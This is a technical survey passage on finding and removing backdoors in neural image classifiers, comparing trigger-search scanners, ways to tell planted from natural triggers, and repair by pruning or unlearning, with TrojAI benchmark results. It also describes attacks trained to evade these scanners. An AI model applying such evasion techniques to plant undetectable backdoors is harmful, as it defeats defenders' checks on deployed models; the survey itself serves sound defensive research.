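| Labels | One search per label | One search per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 searches, 2.4 minutes | 90 searches, 22 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1,000 searches, 4.1 hours | 999,000 searches, 169 days |

In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021), Shen, Liu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse could not finish the pairwise scan of a 23-class TrojAI model in 15 hours. Wang and colleagues suggested that a divide-and-conquer scheme could reduce the extra factor from $N$ to $\log N$, which would mean about 10,000 searches for 1,000 labels, but did not test it.

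### K-Arm: deciding which search to continue

Shen and colleagues show that the shortcut in Neural Cleanse, which finishes only the searches with the smallest early masks, is risky. They sampled 100 backdoored models from each of the first four TrojAI rounds, and after two rounds of optimisation the true target had the smallest mask in only 60% to 70% of them. In one model, the true target's mask stayed larger than many others until the fifth round of optimisation.

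The K-Arm method never permanently drops a search. It is named after a problem in which a gambler facing a row of slot machines must keep choosing whether to stay with the machine that has paid best or try another. Each "arm" is one search. For a model with $N$ classes, there are $N$ arms for triggers that work on all classes and $N(N-1)$ for pairs of classes, for a total of $N^2$.

The program first runs every arm for two rounds. A round ends when the arm finds a smaller trigger that still flips at least 99% of the images, or when it has failed to do so in ten passes over them. After that, the program picks one arm at a time. With probability 0.3 it picks at random, and otherwise it takes the arm with the highest score,

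$$A = \frac{\lVert M_1\rVert_1 - \lVert M\rVert_1}{\text{time spent}} + \frac{\beta}{\lVert M\rVert_1},$$

where $M_1$ is the arm's first working mask, $M$ is its current one and $\beta$ is 100,000. (Shen and colleagues print the first term with the opposite sign, but they describe it as rewarding masks that shrink quickly.)

Early in the scan, an arm's score depends mostly on how fast its mask shrinks. Suppose the mask's norm falls from 30,000 to 20,000 in 20 seconds. The first term, which measures speed, is 500, and the second, which grows as the mask gets smaller, is 5. If the norm is down to 500 after 300 seconds, the first term has fallen to 98 and the second has risen to 200, so the size of the mask counts for more. The mask for an ordinary label may shrink fast at first, but then it stalls, the arm's score drops and the program moves on to another arm. By the end of the scan, the true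 target had the smallest mask in about 90% of the sampled models.

With a million arms, even the two opening rounds take a lot of computation, so Shen and colleagues added a screening step. Poisoning makes the network associate the target label with ordinary features of the images that carried the trigger, so that label tends to score fairly high even on clean images. The program keeps a label only if it ranks in the top quarter on at least 65% of the clean images, or 90% when screening a pair. For networks with 1,000 labels, this reduced the search for triggers that work on all classes from 1,000 arms to 20.

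Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm takes 62% to 99% less time to scan than Neural Cleanse and ABS, a scanner that starts from suspicious neurons. The saving is largest when there are many pairs. In the second TrojAI round, Shen and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse took more than 30,000 seconds per model, while the full version of K-Arm took 341. In the first round, where the models had five labels, the time fell from 624 seconds to 276, a saving of 56%. K-Arm ranked first in two of the competition's first four rounds and second in the other two.

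K-Arm keeps the assumption that triggers are small, and Shen and colleagues explicitly exclude large triggers and filters. They replace the outlier test with a fixed limit, and report a backdoor in a TrojAI model if the smallest mask has a norm below 300. Because K-Arm's mask has a separate entry for each colour channel, this corresponds to about 100 fully overwritten pixels. With a fixed limit, other backdoored labels cannot hide the target, but someone has to choose the limit using models they already know to be clean or backdoored.

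The screening step adds an assumption about how the attacker trained the model. Shen and colleagues tested an attack that lowers the target label's score on clean images during training. On ten models, a moderate version reduced K-Arm's detection accuracy from 100% to 70%, and a stronger one to 40%. The models' own accuracy also fell, from 80% to 71% and 66% respectively, so a buyer who tested them might notice the drop.

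### TABOR: penalties for the wrong shape

K-Arm saves time but still measures a trigger only by its size. Guo and colleagues looked at the triggers that such a search returns by mistake and found four kinds: scattered pixels, very large areas, compact areas that covered the traffic sign itself, and areas that overlapped the planted trigger but extended well beyond it. Their method, TABOR, adds a penalty to the objective for each of these faults.

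The first penalty is on the size of the mask, and the second is on its roughness,

$$s(M) = \sum_{i,j}(M_{i,j}-M_{i,j+1})^2 + \sum_{i,j}(M_{i,j}-M_{i+1,j})^2,$$

which adds up the squared differences between neighbouring entries. A 4-by-4 square in the corner of the image has a roughness of 8, because only its two inner sides border on unchanged pixels. Sixteen isolated pixels have a roughness of 64, although both masks have a norm of 16. (TABOR applies the same two penalties to any colour pattern left outside the mask.)

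For the third penalty, TABOR blanks out the area under the trigger and checks whether the model still classifies the image correctly. If it doesn't, the trigger was probably covering the object. For the fourth, TABOR gives the model the trigger without the image and applies a penalty if the model does not output the target label, which removes pixels that contribute nothing. TABOR then runs the outlier test on a score that combines size, roughness and the corresponding success rates.

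Guo and colleagues tested squares and logos of five sizes on traffic signs and on larger photographs. They report that TABOR correctly determined whether each model had a backdoor, although it typically also flagged some untargeted labels. It recovered some shapes much better than Neural Cleanse did. For an 8-by-8 white square on traffic signs, 95% of the area that TABOR recovered lay inside the planted square, compared with 58% for Neural Cleanse. The gain was small for complicated triggers. TABOR recovered about 11% of the area of a large Firefox logo, and Neural Cleanse recovered 6%.

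These penalties help only if the attacker chooses the expected kind of trigger. Guo and colleagues assume that the trigger is a simple shape or symbol in a corner of the image, reasoning that one in the middle would probably hide something important. The fourth penalty also depends on the trigger being enough by itself, which may not be true if the trigger works only on images of one class.

TABOR did worse on models that other people had backdoored. *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) measured its AUC on four TrojAI rounds. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. TABOR scored 0.71 and 0.66 in the first two rounds, but 0.50 and 0.52 in the next two. Those rounds included colour filters, which a patch search is not designed to find, and polygons that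 varied in shape, size and colour.

### TopoTrigger: fewer pieces and several candidates

Hu and colleagues wanted a looser description of a patch. Their method, TopoTrigger, allows any outline and any position but prefers a mask in one connected piece. To count pieces in a mask with values between 0 and 1, they treat it as a landscape in which higher values are higher ground. As an imaginary water level falls, each peak emerges as an island, and islands later merge where the ground between them surfaces. An island's birth is the level at which it appears, and its death is the level at which it joins a higher one. The penalty is

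$$\sum_{p \neq p^*} \big(\text{birth}(p)-\text{death}(p)\big)^2,$$

where $p^*$ is the most prominent island, which goes unpenalised. If a mask has peaks of 0.9 and 0.7 with a low point of 0.2 between them, the second peak costs $(0.7-0.2)^2 = 0.25$. The search can lower that cost by flattening the second peak or by raising the ground between the two. A long, jagged patch would have a high roughness in TABOR, but it costs nothing here as long as it is connected.

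TopoTrigger also avoids running a separate search for every label by looking for any change that makes the model misclassify an image. The wrong label that is easiest to reach may not be the attacker's target, so the method repeats the search to get three candidate triggers per image, rewarding each new candidate for differing from the earlier ones. This assumes that at least one of the three attempts will find the backdoor.

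On the same four TrojAI rounds, TopoTrigger had an AUC between 0.87 and 0.92, while Neural Cleanse scored between 0.50 and 0.63. In the fourth round, TopoTrigger's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.85 with only one candidate trigger, and to 0.89 without the penalty on separate pieces. The drop from removing the penalty is smaller than the variation between test runs, so the evidence for using several candidates is stronger than the evidence for the penalty.

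Part of TopoTrigger's lead comes from its final step, in which a small network classifies a model as clean or backdoored from the features of its recovered triggers. Hu and colleagues train this network on models that are already labelled, instead of using an outlier test. In the fourth round, the AUC was 0.92 with 800 labelled models and 0.77 with 25. An AUC of 0.77 is still well above the 0.58 that Neural Cleanse scored without labelled models, but a company that has bought a single model of an unusual design may not have even 25 similar labelled models to train on.

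## Deciding whether a recovered trigger was planted, and removing it

All of these scanners report a backdoor when the search returns a suspiciously small trigger, but clean models can have small triggers too. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a clean photo classifier from a public library. A 25-by-25-pixel patch in the top left corner makes it label 78% of hummingbird photos as juncos, another small bird. The patch looks like the eye and beak of a junco. This is a natural trigger, an input change that flips outputs because of what the model learned from ordinary data, with no attacker involved.

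### Why clean models have small triggers

Some classes differ by only a few strong features, so changing those features is enough to turn one into the other. In one clean TrojAI model, two of the traffic signs were blue octagons differing only in the small symbol at the centre. ABS, the scanner that starts from suspicious neurons, recovered a small patch resembling the second sign's symbol. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the model as backdoored.

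A scanner depends on natural triggers being larger than planted ones, but Liu and colleagues found that they often aren't. The planted polygons in TrojAI's second round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When the team let ABS search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, so as not to miss the largest, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models as backdoored.

### How TrojAI probed natural vulnerabilities

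The TrojAI organisers call these weaknesses "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies that someone intended them. To find candidates, they took each team's best detector and looked for clean models that at least half of these detectors got wrong. Reese and colleagues report that in most of the first twelve rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean models met this criterion. In the second round, only two of the 72 clean test models did, although Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of that round's clean training models had natural triggers. The two counts measure different things, since a model can have a natural trigger and still be classified correctly by a well-tuned detector.

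The organisers then compared the candidates with equally large random groups of clean models. In the fourth round, the strength of adversarial training was the only setting that stood out. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs altered to mislead it, and the candidates had usually received the strongest version. This is surprising because the organisers had introduced adversarial training a round earlier to suppress natural triggers, and ABS produced fewer false alarms after that. The organisers did not establish a cause, and many other models with equally strong adversarial training were not commonly misclassified.

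In a more direct test, the organisers attacked the traffic-sign classifiers of the eleventh round with patches. They optimised each patch to make the classifier give a consistent wrong answer, and tried three sizes on the sign and three in the background. The small patches on the sign, which covered 5% to 15% of its area, most closely matched the planted triggers. A large background patch worked on almost every model, because the classifier treated it as the main sign. Small background patches typically had success rates below 20%.

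The optimised patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models, except where the optimisation had rediscovered a planted trigger. Apart from those cases, no small patch on the sign had a success rate above 80%, whereas the planted triggers nearly always worked. Plain black patches and random noise had no effect in the background, and on the sign they were less effective than optimised patches.

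Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack, and that natural vulnerabilities did not distort the competition's scores. But their evidence comes from the eleventh round, where only one of the 108 clean models was a candidate, so it is weak evidence about collections whose classes are as similar as the two blue octagons.

### Trying the trigger on new images

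The easiest check is to apply the recovered trigger to images that the search did not use. A search that uses very few images can find a change that happens to flip all of them. For example, a trigger that works on 80% of a class will flip all of five randomly chosen images about a third of the time, but all of 30 only about once in 800 tries. The risk is greater in practice because the search fits the trigger to the images it has.

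TrojAI's fourth round provided two to five clean images per class, down from 10 to 20 in the previous two rounds. ABS flagged 355 of the 504 clean models when searching for patches, compared with 208 of 504 in the third round, even though Liu and colleagues had lowered the limit on trigger size.

Checking which wrong label the new images receive also helps, because a backdoor usually forces a single label. Huster and Ekwedike measured this in their clothing classifiers by adding a change computed for one image to many others. The most common wrong label accounted for 2% and 3% of all pairings of a change with an image in the two clean networks, and for between 15% and 77% in the eight backdoored networks.

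Testing on new images exposes a trigger that worked only by accident, but it cannot rule out a natural trigger like the junco patch, which works on most hummingbirds because it looks like part of a junco. Raising the required success rate to 80% or more would exclude the junco patch, but it would also exclude a planted trigger whose attacker accepted a lower rate.

### Comparing the neurons it activates

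Liu and colleagues tried to tell planted triggers from natural ones by measuring the distance between the internal activations of images carrying the trigger and those of real images from the target class. A natural trigger adds features of the target class, so the activations should be similar, whereas a planted trigger need not have this effect. But the distance was 0.59 for a planted trigger and 0.74 for the natural trigger in the blue-octagon model, so the planted one looked more natural by this measure.

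They then compared only the 10% of neurons that mattered most to the model's answer, according to a standard attribution method. The distances were 0.22 and 0.21, too close to tell the triggers apart. The neurons that matter for recognising a class do not necessarily distinguish it from another class. In the example with two blue octagons, neurons that respond to blue or to eight-sided shapes may be important for both signs, but they cannot explain why the model outputs one sign rather than the other.

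### Ex-Ray: swapping activations between classes

Ex-Ray finds the neurons that distinguish two classes, then checks whether the recovered trigger works through the same neurons. It adds this check to an existing scanner, which supplies the trigger. Suppose the trigger makes the network classify images of class $V$ as $T$. Ex-Ray splits the network at a later layer. Let $g(x)$ be the activations of image $x$ at that layer, and let $h$ be the rest of the network, which maps activations to an output.

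The program first takes an image $x_V$ of class $V$ and an image $x_T$ of class $T$, and copies some of the activations from each to the other. A mask $M$ says how much to copy for each neuron, with 0 leaving its activation alone, 1 replacing it completely and values in between mixing the two. The swap has to reverse both answers:

$$h\big((1-M)\cdot g(x_V) + M\cdot g(x_T)\big) = T,$$
$$h\big((1-M)\cdot g(x_T) + M\cdot g(x_V)\big) = V.$$

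A mask of all ones satisfies both conditions, because it exchanges the two images' activations. The program starts there and uses gradient descent to make the mask as small as possible. Whenever a swap stops producing the required answer, the program weights that condition much more heavily until the swap works again. To find one mask for the pair of classes, it matches their images at random and optimises over all the matched images together. The result, $M_1$, marks the ordinary difference between the classes.

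Next, the program repeats the procedure with images of class $V$ and the same images stamped with the recovered trigger. This gives a second mask, $M_2$, which marks the features that the trigger adds or removes. Ex-Ray calls the trigger natural if the masks overlap enough:

$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i}, M_{2,i}) \;>\; \beta \cdot \min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i},\; \sum_i M_{2,i}\Big),$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. For example, suppose that a layer has four neurons and $M_1$ is (0, 1, 1, 0.5). If $M_2$ is (0, 1, 0.8, 0), the overlap is 1.8, which is all of the smaller mask, so the trigger is natural. If $M_2$ is (1, 0, 0.2, 0.6), the overlap is 0.7, or 39% of the smaller mask, and the trigger is more likely to be planted.

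With few images, the optimisation may find two different masks that have the same effect. Ex-Ray therefore also exchanges the masks, using $M_1$ to swap activations between plain and stamped images and $M_2$ to swap them between the two classes. If the swaps give the required answers more than 80% of the time in all four directions, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. It reports a model as clean if every recovered trigger is natural.

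The swap has to work in both directions because either adding features of $T$ or suppressing features of $V$ can turn a $V$ into a $T$. A mask that only has to work in one direction can miss the suppression. In one clean model, two one-way masks shared only one neuron even though the trigger was natural.

Liu and colleagues added Ex-Ray to four scanners and tested them on polygon-trigger models from TrojAI's second round. Two of the scanners came from SRI International, a research institute that competed in TrojAI. One used only the institute's trigger search, and the other was SRI's full detector, which includes a classifier trained on 800 labelled models.

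| Scanner | Backdoored models flagged, without → with Ex-Ray | Clean models flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 254 → 198 | 218 → 19 | 71.0% → 88.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | 180 → 127 | 332 → 73 | 48.3% → 73.2% |
| SRI, trigger search only | 164 → 112 | 272 → 97 | 53.6% → 68.5% |
| SRI, full detector | 120 → 119 | 17 → 9 | 85.8% → 88.2% |

The first three scanners were tested on 552 clean models and about half as many backdoored ones, so calling every model clean would have been right about two-thirds of the time. Neural Cleanse did worse than that on its own and only slightly better with Ex-Ray. The gain for ABS is more convincing, although Liu and colleagues had deliberately set its size limit high enough to produce many false alarms. On TrojAI's hidden test models, with settings tuned in advance, Ex-Ray raised the AUC of ABS from 0.74 to 0.89 in the second round and from 0.55 to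 0.90 in the fourth.

But Ex-Ray also dismisses some planted triggers. Across the TrojAI rounds, it missed between 15% and 30% of the backdoored models that ABS had caught. In one of these models, the two classes differed mainly in whether the border was red or white, and the attacker's trigger happened to be a red polygon. An attacker can also cause such misses deliberately. Liu and colleagues trained a backdoored model so that stamped images had activations like those of the target class. ABS with Ex-Ray could still catch it, but only by also flagging 65% of clean models. An attack this strong also reduced the backdoored model's accuracy from 89% to 82%.

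### Penalising the class's own features during the search

Ex-Ray tests a trigger after the search has finished, whereas Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) change the search in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. A search can reach an ordinary label only through the features of its class, but it can also reach a backdoored label through the trigger. If the search is prevented from using the features of the class, it should do badly on every label except the backdoored one.

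They show this exactly for a simple linear classifier, which scores an image $y$ for label $k$ by multiplying it with a list of weights $w_k$. In some of these classifiers, the weights for an ordinary label are a weighted sum of that class's training images, so a search restricted to images at right angles to all of those training images can only find scores of exactly zero. The weights for the target label also include a stamped image $b$ from another class. Part of $b$ lies outside the space that the clean target images span, and the search can use that part to reach a score above zero.

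In a deep network, there is no such clean separation, so Yang and colleagues use a penalty instead of a strict rule. For each label $t$, they first learn a feature mask $v_t$ for the last convolutional layer from ten clean images per class. The network should recognise the class from the features inside the mask and fail to recognise it from the rest. Then they add to the search objective a multiple of

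$$C_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x \in D_t} \max\!\big(0,\; \cos\big(S(z),\, v_t \odot S(x)\big)\big),$$

where $z$ is the stamped image, $D_t$ is the set of clean images of class $t$, $S$ gives the features at that layer and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The cosine is 1 when two sets of features point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. A trigger that makes images look like the target class therefore costs more than one that works through other features.

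They tested the penalty with Neural Cleanse and with MMBD, an earlier detector that does not assume a trigger form. MMBD searches for the image that gives a label the largest lead over its nearest rival, since an unusually large lead suggests a backdoor. The attacker used the least poisoned data that would still plant a working backdoor. In the mixed-label attack, the attacker also stamps the trigger on images of other classes and leaves their labels correct, as the TrojAI organisers did to confine a trigger to one source class. The table gives the percentage of correct scans, which for a backdoored model means scans that found the right target label. The patch worked on one source class in CIFAR-10 and seven in the other datasets.

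| Dataset and models | Neural Cleanse | With penalty | MMBD | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 72 | 70 | 86 | 96 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 94 | 90 | 66 | 96 |
| CIFAR-10, mixed-label patch | 48 | 66 | 40 | 70 |
| Traffic signs, clean | 62 | 74 | 76 | 86 |
| Traffic signs, patch | 90 | 92 | 70 | 92 |
| Traffic signs, mixed-label patch | 44 | 60 | 40 | 58 |
| TinyImageNet, clean | 10 | 28 | 78 | 88 |
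| TinyImageNet, patch | 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| TinyImageNet, mixed-label patch | 84 | 100 | 60 | 66 |

The penalty improved MMBD in every row and usually improved Neural Cleanse. However, Neural Cleanse with the penalty still flagged 72% of the clean TinyImageNet models, so its perfect scores on the backdoored ones are weak evidence that it can tell the two apart. Each figure comes from only ten models, scanned five times each, and repeat scans of one model are not independent. Small differences in the table could be due to chance, but the consistent gains for MMBD probably are not.

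The method shares Ex-Ray's assumption that the planted trigger does not resemble the target class. Yang and colleagues tested an attack that breaks it, in which the target was "dog" and the trigger was a random crop of a dog's face blended into the image. MMBD with the penalty still detected the backdoor in 90% of scans or more, however strongly the attacker blended in the face. (*CSO-LLM* adapts the penalty to language models.)

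### Repairing the model with the recovered trigger

A defender who is convinced that a trigger was planted can use the recovered version to block the attack or repair the model. Neural Cleanse tested three ways of doing this on its six backdoored models.

An input filter leaves the model unchanged. For each image, it averages the activations of the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most to the recovered trigger, and rejects the image if the average is too high. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered images in the four BadNets models. It missed 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan Attack models, where the recovered trigger activates the backdoor's neurons less strongly than the planted one does.

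In neuron pruning, the defender sets the output of those neurons to zero, starting with the ones that respond most, until the recovered trigger stops working. In the traffic-sign model, pruning 30% of the layer's neurons reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. So many neurons had to be pruned because networks are redundant, and lower-ranked neurons can still activate the backdoor after the top 1% are gone. In the YouTube Face model, whose second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons, pruning also removed neurons needed for ordinary faces, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked better, reducing the success rate to below 1% in all four BadNets models while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point.

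Pruning failed on Trojan Square. After Wang and colleagues removed 30% of the neurons, the recovered trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the planted trigger still worked on 87.3%. The two triggers reach the target label largely through different neurons, so disabling one did not disable the other. A defender who had only the recovered trigger to test with would have thought that pruning had worked.

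Unlearning was more reliable. Wang and colleagues took 10% of the original training images (all of them for PubFig), stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of these without changing the labels, and trained the model for one pass on the resulting set. This teaches the model to give the right answer when the trigger is present. The table shows the planted trigger's success rate before and after this training, and the result of training on clean images alone.

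| Model | Accuracy, before → after unlearning | Attack success, before → after unlearning | Attack success after training on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5% → 97.7% | 99.9% → 0.6% | 93.4% |
| GTSRB | 96.5% → 92.9% | 97.4% → 0.1% | 95.7% |
| YouTube Face | 97.5% → 97.9% | 97.2% → 6.7% | 95.1% |
| PubFig | 95.7% → 97.4% | 97.0% → 6.1% | 93.3% |
| Trojan Square | 70.8% → 79.2% | 99.9% → 3.7% | 10.9% |
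| Trojan Watermark | 71.4% → 78.8% | 97.6% → 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the four BadNets models, extra training on clean images barely affected the backdoor, so removing it depended on the recovered trigger. In the Trojan Attack models, the clean images accounted for most of the removal, which explains why unlearning succeeded even though the recovered trigger was a poor match. The experiment also assumes that the defender has a tenth of the training data. Someone with only the model and a small clean set may not get the same results.

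Unlearning a trigger also gives some evidence of whether it was planted. Liu and colleagues applied unlearning to five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models, then searched for triggers again. The average size of the smallest trigger rose from 19 to 97 in the backdoored models, but only from 26 to 60 in the clean ones, which also lost more accuracy. Natural triggers are hard to unlearn because the model needs the same features to recognise the class.

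TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity, which multiplies the proportional drop in attack success by the share of clean accuracy that survives:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}.$$

Unlearning in the traffic-sign model would score 0.96. For the pruned Trojan Square model, the first factor is about 0.90 when measured with the recovered trigger, but only 0.13 with the planted one. A defender cannot calculate the true score, but the TrojAI organisers could because they had planted the triggers themselves.

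Several teams in the programme tried to avoid this problem by repairing models without reconstructing the trigger. In one method, the defender retrains the model on clean images with random labels until it loses both the backdoor and the ability to do its ordinary task, then trains it on the task again. SRI instead trained a separate network to correct the model's internal activations, which reduced the attack success rate on image classifiers to 7% and kept clean accuracy at 96%. Reese and colleagues still describe complete removal as an unsolved scientific problem, because a defender cannot be certain that a repaired model has no backdoor left.

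## Image triggers that are not patches

Attackers can use triggers that change almost every pixel of an image, such as a colour filter, a slight warp, a faint picture blended over the whole frame, or a pattern computed separately for each image. A search for a small mask and a fixed pattern is poorly suited to finding any of these.

### What a mask cannot describe

In Neural Cleanse, a pixel of brightness $x$ becomes $(1-m)x + m\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the trigger's brightness at that pixel, and the search penalises the sum of the mask values $m$. A faint blend fits this formula, but its penalty is large. If the attacker blends a fixed picture into a 32 by 32 image at 20% strength, the mask value is 0.2 at all 1,024 pixels, and the sum is about 205. That is slightly more than the 196 for a solid 14 by 14 square, the largest patch that Neural Cleanse could flag in its traffic-sign model.

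Other triggers do not fit the formula. A filter that raises the contrast might turn $x$ into $1.2x - 0.1$, which would need a mask value of −0.2, and mask values cannot be negative. A warp shifts the content of the image slightly, which changes the edges of objects but not a plain blue sky, so no single pattern can reproduce its effect on every image. With an input-aware trigger, a generator network makes a new pattern for each image, and the attacker trains the classifier to ignore patterns made for other images, so there is no shared pattern to recover.

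A search can still succeed if some patch sets off the same backdoor. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, tested the triggers that Neural Cleanse recovered from backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers. On new images, the recovered trigger worked 92% of the time when the attacker had planted a patch and 91% when the attacker had used a faint blend. The rate was between 64% and 74% for three photo filters, 62% for a warp, and 56% for a trigger that reduces the number of colour levels. So Neural Cleanse did better on the blend than one would expect from the blend's mask norm, but much worse on the triggers that no mask can describe.

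### ABS: stimulating one neuron at a time

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), which Yingqi Liu and colleagues published in 2019, checks a network's hidden neurons for signs of a backdoor before it looks for a trigger. ABS assumes that planting a backdoor compromises some of these neurons, which then raise the score of one label whatever the image shows (*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, 2021).

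ABS runs a clean image through the network up to a hidden layer, sets one neuron to a series of different values, and records how the label scores change. It repeats this for other images and neurons. If one label's score jumps for every image when a neuron reaches a certain value, that neuron is a suspect. ABS then searches for an input pattern that strongly activates the suspect neuron and checks whether the pattern makes the network output that label. The check is needed because a neuron that responds to wheels, for example, may also raise the score for "car" on many images.

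ABS needs very little data, and its first step assumes nothing about what the trigger looks like. However, ABS does assume that stimulating a single neuron can reveal the backdoor, so it may miss one that needs two neurons to be active together. *One-pixel Signature* (2020) criticises ABS for restricting the number of neurons that can interact, and for being weaker when a trigger works on only some classes. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) adds that ABS assumes one backdoor per class. The stimulation step takes time proportional to the number of neurons, so large networks are slow to scan.

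The second step again assumes a form for the trigger, because the program has to construct an input that activates the suspect neuron. If the size limit is high, the program also finds natural triggers in clean models.

### FeatureRE: a plane in the network's features

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) introduces FeatureRE, which replaces the mask and pattern with a small neural network that can alter an image in almost any way. This gives the search so much freedom that it needs a new constraint, which FeatureRE places on the classifier's internal features.

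They reason that a trigger works regardless of what else is in the image. Some of the network's features should therefore take nearly the same values on every triggered image, while the others vary freely. Suppose that a layer has three neurons, and that triggered images always give the third a value of about 9. If we plot each image as a point in three dimensions, the triggered ones all lie near a flat plane at a height of 9. In a layer with more neurons, the equivalent of this plane is a hyperplane. (Strictly, fixing several neurons at once gives a flat surface of lower dimension, but the 2022 paper calls it a hyperplane too.)

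To test this idea, the team backdoored classifiers with six attacks, whose triggers included a patch, a filter, a warp and an input-aware trigger. They selected the 3% of neurons that contributed most to each backdoor. Most triggered images activated these neurons to a similar degree, and clean images did not.

For the search, they split the classifier at its last convolutional layer. Let $A(x)$ be the features of image $x$ at that layer, and let $B$ be the rest of the network. The search looks for an image-altering network $F$ and a feature mask $m$ that solve

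$$\min_{F,\,m}\;\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(B((1-m)\odot A(x)+m\odot p),\,t\big),\qquad p=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} m\odot A(F(x)).$$

Here $t$ is the target label and $p$ is the average of the masked features over the altered images. The program replaces the masked features of a clean image with $p$ and tests whether the classifier then outputs $t$. Because $p$ is computed from actual altered images, the search can't freely choose feature values that no image would produce.

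The search has to respect three limits:

- The altered image must stay close to the original, with a mean squared difference of at most 0.15 after the usual rescaling of the pixels. On CIFAR-10 this allows a typical change of about 8% of the full brightness range.
- The masked features must vary little between altered images, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25. This keeps the altered images near the hyperplane.
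- The mask may cover at most 5% of the features.

The program updates $F$ and $m$ alternately, and reports a backdoor if overwriting the masked features produces the target label for more than 80% of the images. It searches pairs of source and target classes, using K-Arm to decide which search to continue. It also uses a later check by the group behind Ex-Ray to exclude natural triggers.

FeatureRE still assumes that the trigger changes the image only moderately and that the trigger's features are separate from the ordinary ones. An attacker who controls training can try to violate the second assumption. On patch-backdoored models trained to mix the two kinds of feature, detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, although the models' own accuracy also fell, from 94% to 87%. FeatureRE needs about ten clean images per class, and its accuracy drops noticeably with fewer. A scan took about nine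 minutes on CIFAR-10 and two and a half hours on a set of photographs with 200 classes.

The recovered mask can also help repair the network. Reversing the sign of the masked features cut the average success rate of filter, warp and input-aware attacks from 97% to 0.3%, with almost no loss of accuracy. This worked only if the mask was large enough. With a mask limited to 1% of the features, a warp trigger still succeeded 58% of the time.

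### UNICORN: changing the space in which the mask works

UNICORN keeps the mask and the pattern but applies them to a different representation of the image, where a trigger that changes many pixels may be small. For example, a faint ripple across a photograph changes nearly every pixel, but it changes only one or two entries if we describe the photograph by the strength of each wave it contains.

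Nobody tells the defender which representation the attacker's trigger is small in, so UNICORN learns one during the search. It writes the triggered image as

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot\Delta\big),$$

where $\phi$ converts pixels to the new representation and $\phi^{-1}$ converts them back. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. Two neural networks stand in for $\phi$ and its inverse, and the program trains them together with the mask and the pattern.

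This much freedom would let the search turn any image into a picture of the target class, so UNICORN also imposes constraints. Converting an image to the new representation and back must return nearly the same image. The mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation. The triggered image must score at least 0.85 on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. Finally, a small part of the triggered image's internal features must force the target label even when the remaining features come from a different clean image. This last condition, called disentanglement, rests on the same idea as FeatureRE's hyperplane.

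Both the learned representation and the disentanglement condition matter. In one network design, removing the condition reduced the share of new images on which the recovered triggers worked from 94% to about 65%. Adding the condition to Neural Cleanse without the learned representation raised its detection accuracy on a filter trigger only from 52.5% to 55%.

UNICORN still assumes that one mask and one pattern work for every image once it has found the right representation. Its evaluation covers eight attacks, but not an input-aware trigger, which would challenge that assumption most directly. A scan takes 2.7 times as long as one with Neural Cleanse.

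The table combines results from the 2022 and 2023 papers, which both tested CIFAR-10 classifiers of the same design, with 20 backdoored models per attack and 20 clean ones. The two papers used different photo filters. A dash means that neither paper tested the method on that trigger.

| Method | Patch | Filter | Warp | Input-aware | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 19 | 2 | 8 | – | 1 |
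| TABOR | 20 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| K-Arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| TopoTrigger | 18 | 4 | 9 | – | 1 |
| ABS | 18 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 20 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 1 |
| UNICORN | 19 | 20 | 18 | – | 1 |

The patch searches nearly always found patches but usually missed other kinds of trigger. ABS did better on filters and warps but found only three of the 20 input-aware triggers. The advantage of the two newer methods is too large to be chance, but the same team developed both and ran all of these tests. The tests also used only one dataset and one network design.

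### Setting aside the ordinary features first

FeatureRE and UNICORN both run a search for each possible target label. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoids searching label by label by starting with the features that the classifier uses for its ordinary task. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a rival detector, describes this method in two steps.

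In the first step, the program learns a mask $m$ over the features $g(x)$ just before the final classification layer $h$:

$$\min_m\;\ell\big(h(m\odot g(x)),\,y\big)-\ell\big(h((1-m)\odot g(x)),\,y\big).$$

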